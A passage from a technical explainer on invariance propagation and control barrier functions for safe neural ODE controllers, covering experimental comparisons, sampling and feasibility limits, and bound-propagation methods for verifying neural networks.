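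With the safety method in the training loop, invariance propagation had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for BarrierNet and 0.61 for shielding. The spread between models was about 0.1, but with 100 models per method, a 0.09 difference in the averages is unlikely to be chance. More surprisingly, both trainable methods did worse here than when Xiao and colleagues added them after training, so training through the QP did not produce a more accurate model on this task.

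The safety comparison is less informative than the error comparison because the table reports safety only as ticks and crosses. Shielding gets a cross for safety between sampled times, since it guarantees the specification only at the samples. The filter, BarrierNet and invariance propagation all get ticks. There are no counts of violations, so readers can't tell how often shielding failed or by how much.

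### Jensen's inequality

A specification can also be a mathematical law, such as Jensen's inequality. Its simplest case is that, for any convex function g, the average of g(x) and g(y) is at least the value of g at the midpoint of x and y. Xiao and colleagues used g(x) = x² and trained a network with 50 hidden units to output g(x), g(y) and g at the midpoint as x and y changed over time. The specification is that the average of the first two outputs is at least the third.

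For g(x) = x² this difference equals (x − y)²/4. In the training data, x and y start 2 apart and end 0.1 apart, so the true difference falls from 1 to 0.0025 while the three values grow to about 100. A very small relative error in one output is then enough to break the inequality. The plain neural ODE broke it both within the range of the training data and in predictions for later times. The repaired networks satisfied it in both cases.

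The result is a plot of one sequence of pairs, with no error figures. It shows that the method can impose a law on outputs that are already nearly correct. It doesn't show that the network has learned a convex function, which would require the inequality to hold for all pairs and all weightings. Three wrong outputs can also satisfy the inequality.

### Two simulated robots

Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated walking and running robots that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. Each robot's state consists of 17 numbers, such as joint angles. In this task the neural ODE predicts the robot's motion but does not control it. Xiao and colleagues imposed 34 constraints on each robot, which kept the state within the range of values in the dataset. "Safe" therefore means within that range, which may differ from the range a real joint can tolerate.

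The repairs changed between 17 and 170 output weights and left accuracy almost unchanged. The error stayed at 1.06 for Walker2d and fell from 2.17 to 2.13 for HalfCheetah. The safety score rose from −1.78 to 0.0, which means the predictions reached a limit but did not cross it.

The comparison method was truncation, which moves any state outside the limits to the nearest permitted state. Its safety score was −8.13, far worse than the score with no safety method. It is hard to see why truncation would make safety worse. The predictions may have left the permitted range between the clipped points, where truncation does nothing. Until someone explains the score, it is weak evidence against truncation.

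### Overtaking with noisy lidar

In the driving task, a car has to overtake another. It starts behind the other car at 18 m/s, while the other car moves at a constant 13.5 m/s. A disc of radius R covers the other car. The specification b ≥ 0, where b is the squared distance from the disc's centre minus R², guarantees that the cars do not collide. A barrier-based controller produced the training data, 200 safe trajectories of 100 steps each. At run time, the QP altered the 100 lidar readings that the network received.

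Xiao and colleagues tested four methods on 100 cases with noisy lidar:

| Method | Trajectory error | Average smallest margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 0.46 | −13.1 | −17.26 |
| Fixed filter | 0.96 | 27.69 | 24.60 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 8.51 | 7.69 |
| Invariance propagation | 0.36 | 1.97 | 1.83 |

The paper calls the average margin "conservativeness". Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023) define this term in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* as the smallest distance to the obstacle on each test trajectory, averaged over all trajectories. The last column is presumably the lowest value in any of the 100 cases.

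The plain network's average was −13.1 with a spread of 1.49, so it must have entered the disc in nearly every case. The other three methods never entered it. BarrierNet followed the reference trajectory slightly more closely than invariance propagation, which kept the smallest positive margin.

Xiao and colleagues also tried compressing the lidar scan from 100 readings to 12 features with a small convolutional network, so that the QP had fewer unknowns. The results were similar.

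### Is a small margin good?

If a controller's model of the world is exact, any positive margin is safe, and a wider margin only lengthens the path. In this sense, invariance propagation was the least conservative of the three safe methods.

The margin is also the only room for error. Scores as low as −17.26 suggest that the table lists values of b, in square metres, rather than distances. Since b cannot fall below −R², the disc's radius must then be at least 4.15 m. A value of 1.83 puts the car at most 21 cm outside the disc, compared with at most 84 cm for BarrierNet and 2.3 m for the fixed filter. If the computer had the other car's position wrong by half a metre, the car could enter the disc while the calculated b was still positive. This would not necessarily mean a collision, because the disc may include some spare room.

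The noisy lidar did not test this. The noise affects the network's proposed command, which the QP then corrects using the barrier inequality. That inequality takes the cars' positions from other sources, and Xiao and colleagues describe no noise on those.

The controller with the smallest margin does not always drive best. Xiao, Allen and Rus trained a later controller to imitate an optimiser that plans the whole manoeuvre. In their overtaking test, the optimiser's smallest margin was 4.8, while the trained controller's averaged 1.3 and was 0.7 in the worst case. The controller passed closer to the obstacle than the optimiser's best plan did, but this counts as an improvement in a table where lower is better.

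### What the design limits

The networks in the spiral, convexity and robot tasks had one hidden layer of 50 or 64 units. The driving network was larger, with hidden layers of up to 512 units, but still tiny by current standards. The method may work less well on deeper networks, where Xiao and colleagues observed that the gradients used for repairs tend to vanish. They suggest other architectures as a remedy but did not test them.

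A barrier-based procedure generated the training data for driving and for part of the spiral experiment. Such data suit a barrier-based repair because the desired trajectory already satisfies a similar inequality. A human driver might pass at a distance that no simple α reproduces, in which case the repairs could reduce accuracy more.

The 100 driving cases also provide little evidence about rare failures, so the assurance of safety has to come from the theorems. A controller that failed in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

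The team that developed the method also ran all the comparisons and tuned the competing methods. No other group seems to have published a replication. Huang and colleagues also work on forward invariance in neural ODEs, but they developed a separate method, so their results neither confirm nor contradict these.

### Later work

The same researchers still use the barrier inequality and the smallest-change QP, but their main follow-ups no longer alter the network's weights or sensor readings.

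The most closely related work is the 2023 controller of Xiao, Allen and Rus. As before, a neural ODE produces the commands to a car, and one extra differentiation makes the constraint linear. But the QP directly corrects the rates of change of the steering angle and the acceleration, so it has 2 unknowns, compared with 100 in the lidar version. Xiao, Allen and Rus acknowledge that the QP may have no solution, because it also enforces limits on the commands themselves. In 100 overtaking cases with lidar noise of 40% of the sensor's range, the controller stayed safe and the plain neural ODE did not. Each step took 0.038 seconds with an adaptive solver, or 0.006 seconds with fixed time steps, compared with 1.235 seconds for the optimiser it imitates. The training data came from that optimiser rather than a barrier-based controller, which removes one weakness of the earlier driving test.

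*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to diffusion models, which plan a robot's path by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The QP corrects the path after each denoising step, and "time" in the barrier inequality counts these steps instead of seconds. Random noise usually violates the specification at the start, so ordinary forward invariance is not enough. The method instead requires the path to enter the safe set before the last step and remain there, a property called finite-time diffusion invariance. A path can get stuck against an obstacle while the noise is still large, so two of the method's three versions start with a loose constraint and gradually tighten it.

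In a maze, the worst specification value improved from −0.983 to about −0.0000002. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining negative value to computational error or to what happens between samples. Its size is consistent with 32-bit rounding error. The average task score fell from 1.016 to 0.770 with the basic version, though scores varied widely between runs. Each denoising step took about 15 times as long. In a robot-arm task, the average reward rose from 0.650 to 0.925, perhaps because the constraints prevented collisions that would have spoiled the task. These results concern planned paths, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between planning a path and controlling a robot along it.

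Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024) write in *ABNet* that barrier-based learning generally scales poorly, is hard to train and tends to produce unstable signals when the inputs are noisy. To address these problems, they combine several BarrierNets, each of which can focus on a different part of the observation, so that engineers can enlarge the model in stages. They report a proof of safety for the combined model and better robustness than existing models in obstacle avoidance, manipulation and camera-based driving.

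Other work continues in both directions. *Opt-ODENet* (2025) adds differentiable QP layers to a neural ODE to obtain controllers that are stable as well as safe. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) extends finite-time diffusion invariance to several robots that plan together, assuming that the barrier functions are smooth and the constraints can be met. It also adds a safety filter for the commands that the robots carry out.

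Physical tests are rarer than simulated ones. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) use barrier and Lyapunov functions to guide a diffusion model as it plans a path, and a conventional optimiser refines the path at each denoising step. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a robot arm, and they also ran the system on a real arm. Like invariance propagation, their method uses barrier functions, but it does not repair a network's weights.

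## When does the backward guarantee hold, and when does it fail?

The theorems behind invariance propagation guarantee that the output stays safe if the barrier inequality holds at every instant. In practice, the guarantee depends on whether a computer can keep that inequality true while the network runs.

### Between two time steps

The algorithm solves its QP only once per step of the numerical solver. Take the point at (1.1, 0) again, which the QP slowed to a velocity of about (−0.477, 0.5). If the computer holds this velocity for t time units, then

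h = 0.21 − 1.05t + 0.478t².

After 0.1 time units, h is about 0.11, so the point is still outside the disc. It enters the disc at about t = 0.22, and h is about −0.20 at t = 0.5. The next QP would push the point outwards, since the inequality makes h increase wherever it is negative, but by then the point has already violated the specification.

Xiao and colleagues list safety between samples as an advantage of their method over shielding. The theorem supports this claim in continuous time, but the algorithm needs something extra to stay safe between samples. Wei Xiao, the paper's first author, later worked on this problem in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it within five seconds, with commands updated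 every 0.1 seconds. Under an ordinary high-order barrier controller, the robot crossed the obstacle's edge when it started out heading straight for the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side.

The usual remedy is to ask for slightly more than the barrier inequality at each sample. Let T be the length of a step, and suppose that the second derivative of h never falls below −η during the step. With α(h) = kh, the stricter condition is

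dh/dt + kh ≥ Tη/2.

Integrating the bound on the second derivative twice shows that, at any time τ within the step,

h(t + τ) ≥ (1 − kτ)·h(t) + (η/2)·τ·(T − τ).

The second term is never negative, and the first is non-negative throughout the step if kT is at most 1. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) proved a result of this form in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter on it in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*.

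In the disc example k is 5, so a step may last at most 0.2 time units, just short of the 0.22 at which the point enters the disc. At constant velocity h curves upwards, so η is zero and the condition needs no margin. But if the computer holds the weights constant instead, the velocity changes as the point moves, and h may curve downwards. With η = 2 and T = 0.1, the margin is 0.1, which lowers the maximum speed at which the point may approach the disc from 0.477 to 0.432.

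For a hidden layer, the same argument applies to ψ₁ and the multiplier in α₂. Xiao and colleagues used a multiplier of 100 for the hidden-layer repairs in their spiral experiment, so the proof would need steps of 0.01 or less. Steps as long as the 0.025 spacing between their training points would be too long. The proof doesn't cover steps that break the condition, but such steps don't necessarily cause a violation, and the repaired curves did stay outside the discs.

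### What the margin costs

A margin makes part of the safe set unusable, and how much depends on how tightly we can bound the change during a step. Breeden and colleagues compared four bounds on a simulated wheeled robot driving around an obstacle of radius 10. The table gives the margin added to the inequality and the smallest loss of safe space, measured in h, that any choice of α allows:

| Basis of the bound | Margin, T = 0.1 | Loss, T = 0.1 | Loss, T = 0.01 | Loss, T = 0.001 |
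|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants, exponential formula | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz constants, linear formula | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change over the reachable set | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The exponential formula comes from earlier work and is useful here only if the steps are very short. Making the steps ten times shorter reduces the loss a hundredfold with the second-derivative bound, but only tenfold with the linear formula. The robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide only with the second-derivative margin.

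These results do not transfer directly to invariance propagation. The computer needs the margin η before it solves the QP, so η has to cover every input the QP could return. Breeden and colleagues and Chaubey and colleagues both assume bounded inputs, but unbounded network weights can make h curve downwards arbitrarily fast, so there may be no finite η. An engineer could limit the weights, or could solve the QP first, bound the curvature for that solution, and shorten the step if necessary. Both approaches require computing a guaranteed bound on the derivatives of a neural network.

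*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) handles the gap without using derivatives of h. Its condition compares h at the next sample with h now and adds a buffer for what happens in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. Its main theorem shows that a slightly larger set is forward invariant if the error from holding the input is small enough, which fast sampling can achieve. This suits an engineer who can draw the forbidden disc slightly larger than necessary.

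A margin can also make the QP infeasible. In the robot test of Liu and colleagues, the controller with the margin never hit the obstacle, but its QP became infeasible from every starting direction they discuss. The safety constraint was too strict for the two directions nearest the obstacle, and the deadline for reaching the target caused the infeasibility at two wider angles. A relaxed version reached the target each time. Without relaxation, ψ₁ must end the step at or above a certain positive value. The relaxed QP can lower this minimum as far as zero, which gives up some distance from the boundary but keeps the proof valid. The proof still needs a true upper bound on the second derivative of ψ₁, but the simulations estimate that bound from five points per step.

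### Does a solution always exist?

As the disc example showed, the QP has no solution when the adjustable weights do not affect dh/dt and the inequality does not already hold. Xiao and colleagues argue in their appendix that suitable weights exist because weights are "usually unconstrained", but that argument fails in this case.

This happens if all the adjustable weights belong to one hidden unit whose activation is currently zero, while the fixed weights drive the point towards the disc. An activation close to zero is nearly as bad. The spiral network uses the activation function tanhshrink, a − tanh(a), which is only about 0.00033 at a = 0.1. The disc example requires the velocity to rise by 0.523, so a weight on this unit would have to change by about 1,600. If a then rises to 0.5 before the next QP, the same change adds about 60 to the velocity.

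A better argument for existence applies when all the weights and constant terms of the output layer are adjustable. Setting them all to zero stops the motion, so dh/dt is zero and the inequality reduces to α(h) ≥ 0, which is true at every safe state. This works for any number of specifications at once, as long as they do not change over time. It also works when only some columns of weights are adjustable, if at least one of their units is active, because that unit's column can cancel the rest of the velocity.

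The gradient of h can also vanish. For an output layer, this is harmless inside the safe set, because the inequality again reduces to α(h) ≥ 0, which holds there. Outside the safe set, the QP can fail. For example, at the centre of the disc, h is −1 and its gradient is zero, so with α(h) = 5h the inequality becomes −5 ≥ 0, which is false.

For a hidden layer, a vanishing gradient can leave no valid u even in the middle of the safe set. Suppose the cart's velocity is tanh(θ), the specification is 1 − x² ≥ 0, and α₁ and α₂ are both multiplication by 1. At the centre of the track, u has no effect on ψ₂, which equals 1 − 2tanh²(θ). If the cart passes the centre at a speed of 0.9, ψ₂ is −0.62 for every u. Yet h and ψ₁ are both 1, so the theorem requires a solution at this state.

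Here the engineer can fix the problem by choosing multipliers whose product is at least 2. According to the appendix, suitable α functions can always be found, but its argument is based on the starting state and doesn't establish that the same functions still work at the states the system reaches later.

For a single constraint with unlimited input, the test is whether the constraint's remaining terms are non-negative wherever the input has no effect. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) applies such a test to a system with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u, whose state must stay out of the ellipse where x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² is less than 1. The input u has no effect on h where x₁ = 2x₂, but there dh/dt is 3x₂², so the system moves away from the ellipse by itself. The QP therefore has a solution at every safe state for any positive multiplier.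 The certificate is for linear systems. For a neural ODE, the same test means checking every state where the network's activations or derivatives cancel.

### Several specifications at once

Two constraints can conflict even if each has a solution on its own. Suppose the point is at the origin, below two unit discs centred at (−0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.7). The network moves it upwards at 0.5, and the engineer lets the QP adjust only the weights for horizontal velocity. With α(h) = 5h, the left disc requires a horizontal velocity of at least 0.03, and the right disc requires at most −0.03. To satisfy both constraints, the point must climb more slowly, which the QP could achieve if it could also adjust the weights for vertical velocity.

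A physical system usually can't stop instantly, so the zero-velocity argument doesn't help. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, call feasibility one of the main challenges for barrier-based QPs, especially when the control limits are tight and the relative degree is high. They add a barrier constraint that keeps the system in states where the QP has a solution, and they design it never to conflict with the existing constraints. They demonstrate the method on adaptive cruise control.

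Engineers can also check for conflicts before deployment. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes this check as difficult in general and presents a method that aims to prove or disprove that the constraints are compatible. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which engineers can design each barrier function separately and still know that all of them are feasible together, but each design has to assume that less control is available than there really is.

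The proofs need the QP to have a solution at every state and the chosen input to vary smoothly enough with the state. For systems with upper and lower limits on their outputs, *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which the QP always has exactly one solution and that solution is Lipschitz.

With time steps, the system also needs spare control at every safe state, including on the boundary. Breeden and colleagues show that if some permitted input always satisfies the barrier inequality with at least m to spare, the QP with the second-derivative margin has a solution for all sufficiently short steps. The step may be at most 2m/M, where M is the largest possible downward curvature of h, and it must also meet a second limit that depends on α. Chaubey and colleagues point out that requiring more spare control shrinks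 the set they can certify. Their filter does not guarantee that the QP will remain feasible, although it did on every trajectory in their simulations.

Nobody seems to have published such a check for invariance propagation. Algorithm 1 also doesn't specify what to do when the QP has no solution, and a deployed system would need to handle that case.

### Saturated units and deep networks

In the earlier example with dx/dt = tanh(θ), the control u is multiplied by the slope of tanh. The slope is about 0.79 at θ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at θ = 3, where the unit is saturated, meaning that changes in its input hardly affect its output. The weight must change about 80 times as fast at θ = 3 as at θ = 0.5 to have the same effect on the velocity.

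For example, suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, each limit has its own specification, every α function is multiplication by 1, and the QP runs every 0.1 time units. The system starts at x = 0 with a trained weight of 3. The theorem covers this state, and the QP has a solution, u ≈ −100. After one step the weight is about −7, the unit is saturated in the other direction, and x is moving towards −1 at almost full speed. The slope is now about 0.000003, so the next QP returns u ≈ 300,000. After the second step the weight is about 31,000, which is so large that the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero, and the third QP has no solution. By then x is only about 0.06, but it is moving towards 1 with nothing to stop it.

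In continuous time, the weight would have passed through zero and slowed down as the slope recovered. A much shorter step would therefore prevent this failure, and larger multipliers in α would postpone the first intervention. A network with many adjustable weights could also spread the repair across unsaturated units. But checking the QP's solution would not reveal the problem in advance, because the first two QPs are feasible and their solutions satisfy every constraint at the moment of sampling.

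Depth makes small coefficients more likely, because the effect of an early weight on the velocity is a product of slopes and weights from all the later layers. Three saturated units in a row, each with a slope of 0.1, reduce the effect by a factor of 1,000. Xiao and colleagues report this vanishing gradient for deeper networks. During training, it means that an early weight hardly changes, but in a safety QP the tiny coefficient forces a very large change in the weight, because the constraint has no slack. Adjusting the output layer avoids the problem, because no activation function lies between its weights and the velocity.

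The need for smooth activation functions rules out ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Its slope is exactly zero for negative inputs, so a hidden weight on a unit with negative input would have no influence. Smooth functions can also cause difficulty because their slopes can be very small. Tanhshrink's slope is small for inputs near zero rather than for large inputs, and at 0.1 it is also about 0.01.

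### What the computer has to know

In the spiral task, every term in the inequality comes from the network and the specification. In the driving task, the inequality also depends on a model of the vehicle and on the other car's state. Xiao and colleagues use a simple vehicle model with a position, a heading and a speed, and assume that the other car moves at a constant speed. The network receives both cars' states alongside the lidar scan.

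The cruise-control example relied on one of these assumptions, that the leading car keeps its speed. With a margin of 6 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the following car then had to brake at 4 m/s². If the leading car is actually braking at 3 m/s², the following car must brake at 7 m/s². The QP would still be feasible and its solution would satisfy the inequality as written, but the inequality would wrongly treat the leading car's speed as constant.

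An engineer can replace the unknown acceleration with its worst case. If the leading car might brake at up to 8 m/s², the requirement becomes 12 m/s², which is beyond the brakes of an ordinary car. The following car would have to keep a larger distance from the beginning, so protection against missing knowledge again uses up safe space and makes feasibility harder. (Errors in sensors and models affect forward methods as well.)

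The engineer must also know the specification. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave learning specifications from data to future work.

### What exactly has been proved safe?

Invariance propagation proves nothing about the weights that training produces. In the spiral experiment, the QP kept the curve outside the discs without changing the trained weights. If someone ran the same weights without the QP, the curve would enter a disc again.

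The repaired weights do not make the network safe on their own either. In the disc example, the repair was right for a point at (1.1, 0) and a particular hidden-layer output, but the same weights might steer the point into the disc from another position. The guarantee applies to the trained network, QP and numerical solver together, and it holds only while the solver keeps finding QP solutions in time.

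Verification only checks whether a fixed network's trained weights are already safe. It can't repair an unsafe network, whereas invariance propagation can make one usable. But a verified network needs no solver at run time, and the engineer knows in advance that it will behave safely wherever the proof applies. With invariance propagation, the engineer learns how often and how strongly the QP intervenes only by running the system.

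A sound verifier that works with sets covers every point of the region it is given, although it may fail to reach an answer. Xiao and colleagues object that verification approaches cannot ensure coverage of the entire state space, which is true of methods that only check sampled points.

A method can also combine run-time enforcement with advance proof. Chaubey and colleagues first compute a barrier function along with a controller that provably keeps the system inside the barrier's safe set in continuous time. They use this controller only to prove that a permitted action exists at every certified state. At run time, a QP chooses the actual action. An equivalent proof for invariance propagation would have to show that the adjustable weights retain enough influence over the output across a whole region of states, which requires guaranteed bounds on what the network's layers compute.

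## How are sets of inputs carried forward through the layers of a fixed network?

Bound propagation runs a set of inputs through a network at once. For the method to be sound, the set computed at each step must contain every value the network can produce there, though it may also contain values the network can't produce. Methods differ mainly in how they describe the set, which determines how much they overestimate it.

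### Intervals

The simplest description is one interval for each number in a layer. Suppose the entries of z lie between the limits l and u, and the next layer computes ReLU(Wz + b). An entry of Wz + b is largest when each z with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each z with a negative weight is at its lower limit. If W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, the lower and upper limits are

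W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we can apply it to the lower and upper limits and continue to the next layer. The calculation takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network.

The same idea works outside neural networks. In *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) show that you can get sound bounds on a function made of several steps by chaining interval rules for the steps, provided each rule gives an interval containing all possible results of its step.

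The small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. When x is between −1 and 1, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their intervals gives [0, 2] for y. The true range is [0, 1], since y = 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1. The intervals for the two units are exact. The error comes only from adding them, because interval addition allows the units to vary independently even though both depend on the same x.

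For the same reason, interval bounds depend on how a formula is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare two forms of the same function, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 4], for the first form and [−1, 4] for the second.

### Lines instead of numbers

Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding the output between two linear functions of the input. CROWN is a widely used version, and Li and colleagues give its rule for each kind of layer.

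An affine layer, Wz + b, is already linear, so its bounds are exact. For a ReLU whose input a lies between l and u, there are three cases. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is a. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is uncertain, and the rule puts it between two lines:

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

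The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To bound it from above, we replace each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. We then substitute Wz + b for each a, which gives a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. We repeat these steps until only the network's input remains, which gives a bound of the form c·x + d. To find the largest value of this bound over a box of inputs, we set each entry of x to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

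In the example, the two upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their slopes cancel, so they add up to 1, which is the exact upper limit. The lower lines add up to (α₁ − α₂)x. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, this sum is zero, which is the exact lower limit. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the computed lower limit would be −1.

CROWN substitutes backward from the output to the input, but it still belongs to the forward family because the network's weights are fixed and the result covers a whole set of inputs.

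The ReLU rule needs the limits l and u of every hidden unit before the substitution can start. Li and colleagues compute these limits by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to each unit. They say that one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another set shape that records shared dependence. It writes every number as a centre plus multiples of shared terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which may take any value from −1 to 1. Affine layers are again exact. An uncertain ReLU becomes

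λa + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2,

where e is a new term that covers the error.

For x = e₁, the two units in the example become 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃. The e₁ terms cancel in the sum, so its range is [0, 1], which is again exact. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes.

### Branch and bound

The other way to gain precision is to split the input set. If we split [−1, 1] at 0, the first unit of the example is zero on the left half and the second is zero on the right half. Plain intervals then give an output range of [0, 1] on both halves, which is exact. The split point matters, since splitting at 0.5 would give an upper limit of 1.5 for the output on [−1, 0.5].

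Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds on each piece, discards those whose bounds prove the property, and splits the others. If no pieces are left, it has proved the property for the whole set. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, then tries a single pass without splitting, and splits only if both are inconclusive.

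When the input has several entries, the verifier must choose which one to split. It can cut the longest side of the box, or use the coefficients c of the linear bound and cut the side where |cᵢ| times the width is largest. The second choice is usually better because it estimates how much each input loosens the bound. Davis et al. (2026) studied lookahead, which tries out possible splits before committing to one, and report that it consistently sped up the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

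One drawback of splitting the input is that the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Harapanahalli and colleagues cut a two-dimensional square into 1,024 equal pieces, 32 along each side. Cutting a six-dimensional box equally finely would take more than a billion pieces.

The other drawback is that splitting can fail to prove properties that hold with no margin. With 1,024 pieces, the lower limit for x² + 2x + 1 on [−1, 1] rises from −1 to about −0.004. But intervals never prove that this expression is non-negative, however many pieces are used, because the piece that starts at −1 always has a lower limit below zero.

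Verifiers can also split on an uncertain ReLU instead of on the input. In one branch they assume the unit's input is at least zero, and in the other that it is at most zero. The unit is linear in both branches, so splitting every uncertain unit makes the whole network linear in each resulting branch. There are finitely many branches, so a verifier that solves each linear case exactly is complete. But n uncertain units produce up to 2ⁿ branches, and a practical verifier often runs out of time before it finishes checking them.

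### What α and β optimise

α,β-CROWN gets its name from two groups of numbers that it adjusts to make the bounds tighter.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier optimises the bounds on the hidden units together with the bound on the output.

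The β values use the assumptions that ReLU splits introduce. Suppose a network computes 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), which equals |x₁ − x₂|, for inputs between −1 and 1. In the branch where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the output is x₁ − x₂. This expression falls as low as −2 over the whole square, but the points where it is negative lie outside the branch. The branch is a triangle, so the verifier cannot exclude those points by shrinking the input box.

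The verifier subtracts β(x₁ − x₂) from the expression, where β is at least zero. This term is never negative within the branch, so subtracting it cannot raise the expression, and the result is still a sound lower bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes zero, which is the exact lower limit. Each split adds its own β, and the verifier optimises these values along with the slopes.

The developers continue to add to this core. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), they describe a technique that removes the parts of a piece where the property is already certain, and they report that it cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

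### Networks joined to a physical system

Back-substitution also works on functions that are not neural networks. α,β-CROWN accepts any computation graph, which is a function broken down into elementary operations with no loops, as long as it has a linear upper and lower bound for each operation. It has these bounds for sine, division, tanh and many others.

For a product xy, for example, we know that (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is at least zero when l_x and l_y are the lower limits of x and y. Multiplying this out gives

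xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

which is a valid lower bound and linear in x and y. The other combinations of limits give a second lower bound and two upper bounds.

The graph can therefore contain the equations of the physical system as well as the controller. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the cart's next position is x + 0.1u, and the controller is u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Since u equals −x, the next position is 0.9x, and a cart that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.9 and 0.9 after one step.

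Intervals give an upper limit of 1.1, which is beyond the end of the track. The interval for the controller, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, is exact, so a better bound on the controller alone would not help. The error comes from adding x = 1 to 0.1u with u = 1, although the controller never pushes right at the right-hand end.

If we put the whole step into one graph, back-substitution gives the upper bound

0.05 + (0.95 − 0.1α)x,

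where α is the slope of the lower line for ReLU(x). At x = 1 this is 1.0 with α = 0 and 0.9 with α = 1, so optimising the slope makes the bound exact. The zonotope from before gives 0.95, since its new error terms do not cancel here.

Li and colleagues extend the graph with the steps of the chain rule, so that the same procedure also computes guaranteed bounds on a network's gradient. The margins for sampled controllers in the previous section depend on these bounds.

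### Limits that training cannot remove

The weights affect how tight the bounds are, but for some functions no weights make the bounds exact.

The function |x| is already an example for intervals. Suppose a ReLU network of any depth, with any weights, computes |x| near zero, and its input ranges from −s to t, where s and t are at least zero. If this interval is small enough, every unit whose input is non-zero at x = 0 stays on or stays off. For a unit whose input is exactly zero there, the upper limit is unchanged and the lower limit becomes zero. Every step is then a simple sum, so the upper limit for the output has the form ps + qt, where the weights determine p and q.

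The true maximum on [0, t] is t, so q must be at least 1 for the bound to be sound. The same argument on [−s, 0] shows that p must be at least 1. The upper limit on [−t, t] is therefore at least 2t, which is twice the true maximum.

Linear bounds are exact for |x|, but they can be too loose when a network has two inputs. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of x₁ and x₂. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum output is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 3 and linear bounds give 2.

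No other weights can make these bounds exact on every square. The argument applies to all single-neuron convex relaxations, which replace each uncertain ReLU, independently of the other units, with a convex set of allowed input-output pairs. CROWN's two lines are one example. The tightest such relaxation is the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line.

Any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers can take as its input set a small square centered at (c, c) that extends ε in each direction.

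1. At the corners (c + ε, c − ε) and (c − ε, c + ε), the output is c + ε. The permitted sets are convex, so they also permit the average of these two runs, which has the input (c, c) and the output c + ε.
2. At all but finitely many points of any stretch of the diagonal, a unit that is uncertain in every such square has an input of exactly zero along the diagonal nearby. If we raise both inputs by ε and leave the outputs of the uncertain units as they are, the inputs of those units do not change. The relaxation therefore permits this combination as well.
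3. The output has now risen by ε to c + 2ε. But the true maximum over the square is c + ε.

This matters in control because a specification with several obstacles often uses the smallest of several distances, and a minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed.

Branch and bound avoids this problem. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes the bound exact with two branches, and splitting the input into squares makes the error shrink as the squares do. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, extra constraints that can link several units and so avoid the single-neuron limit.

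### Certified training

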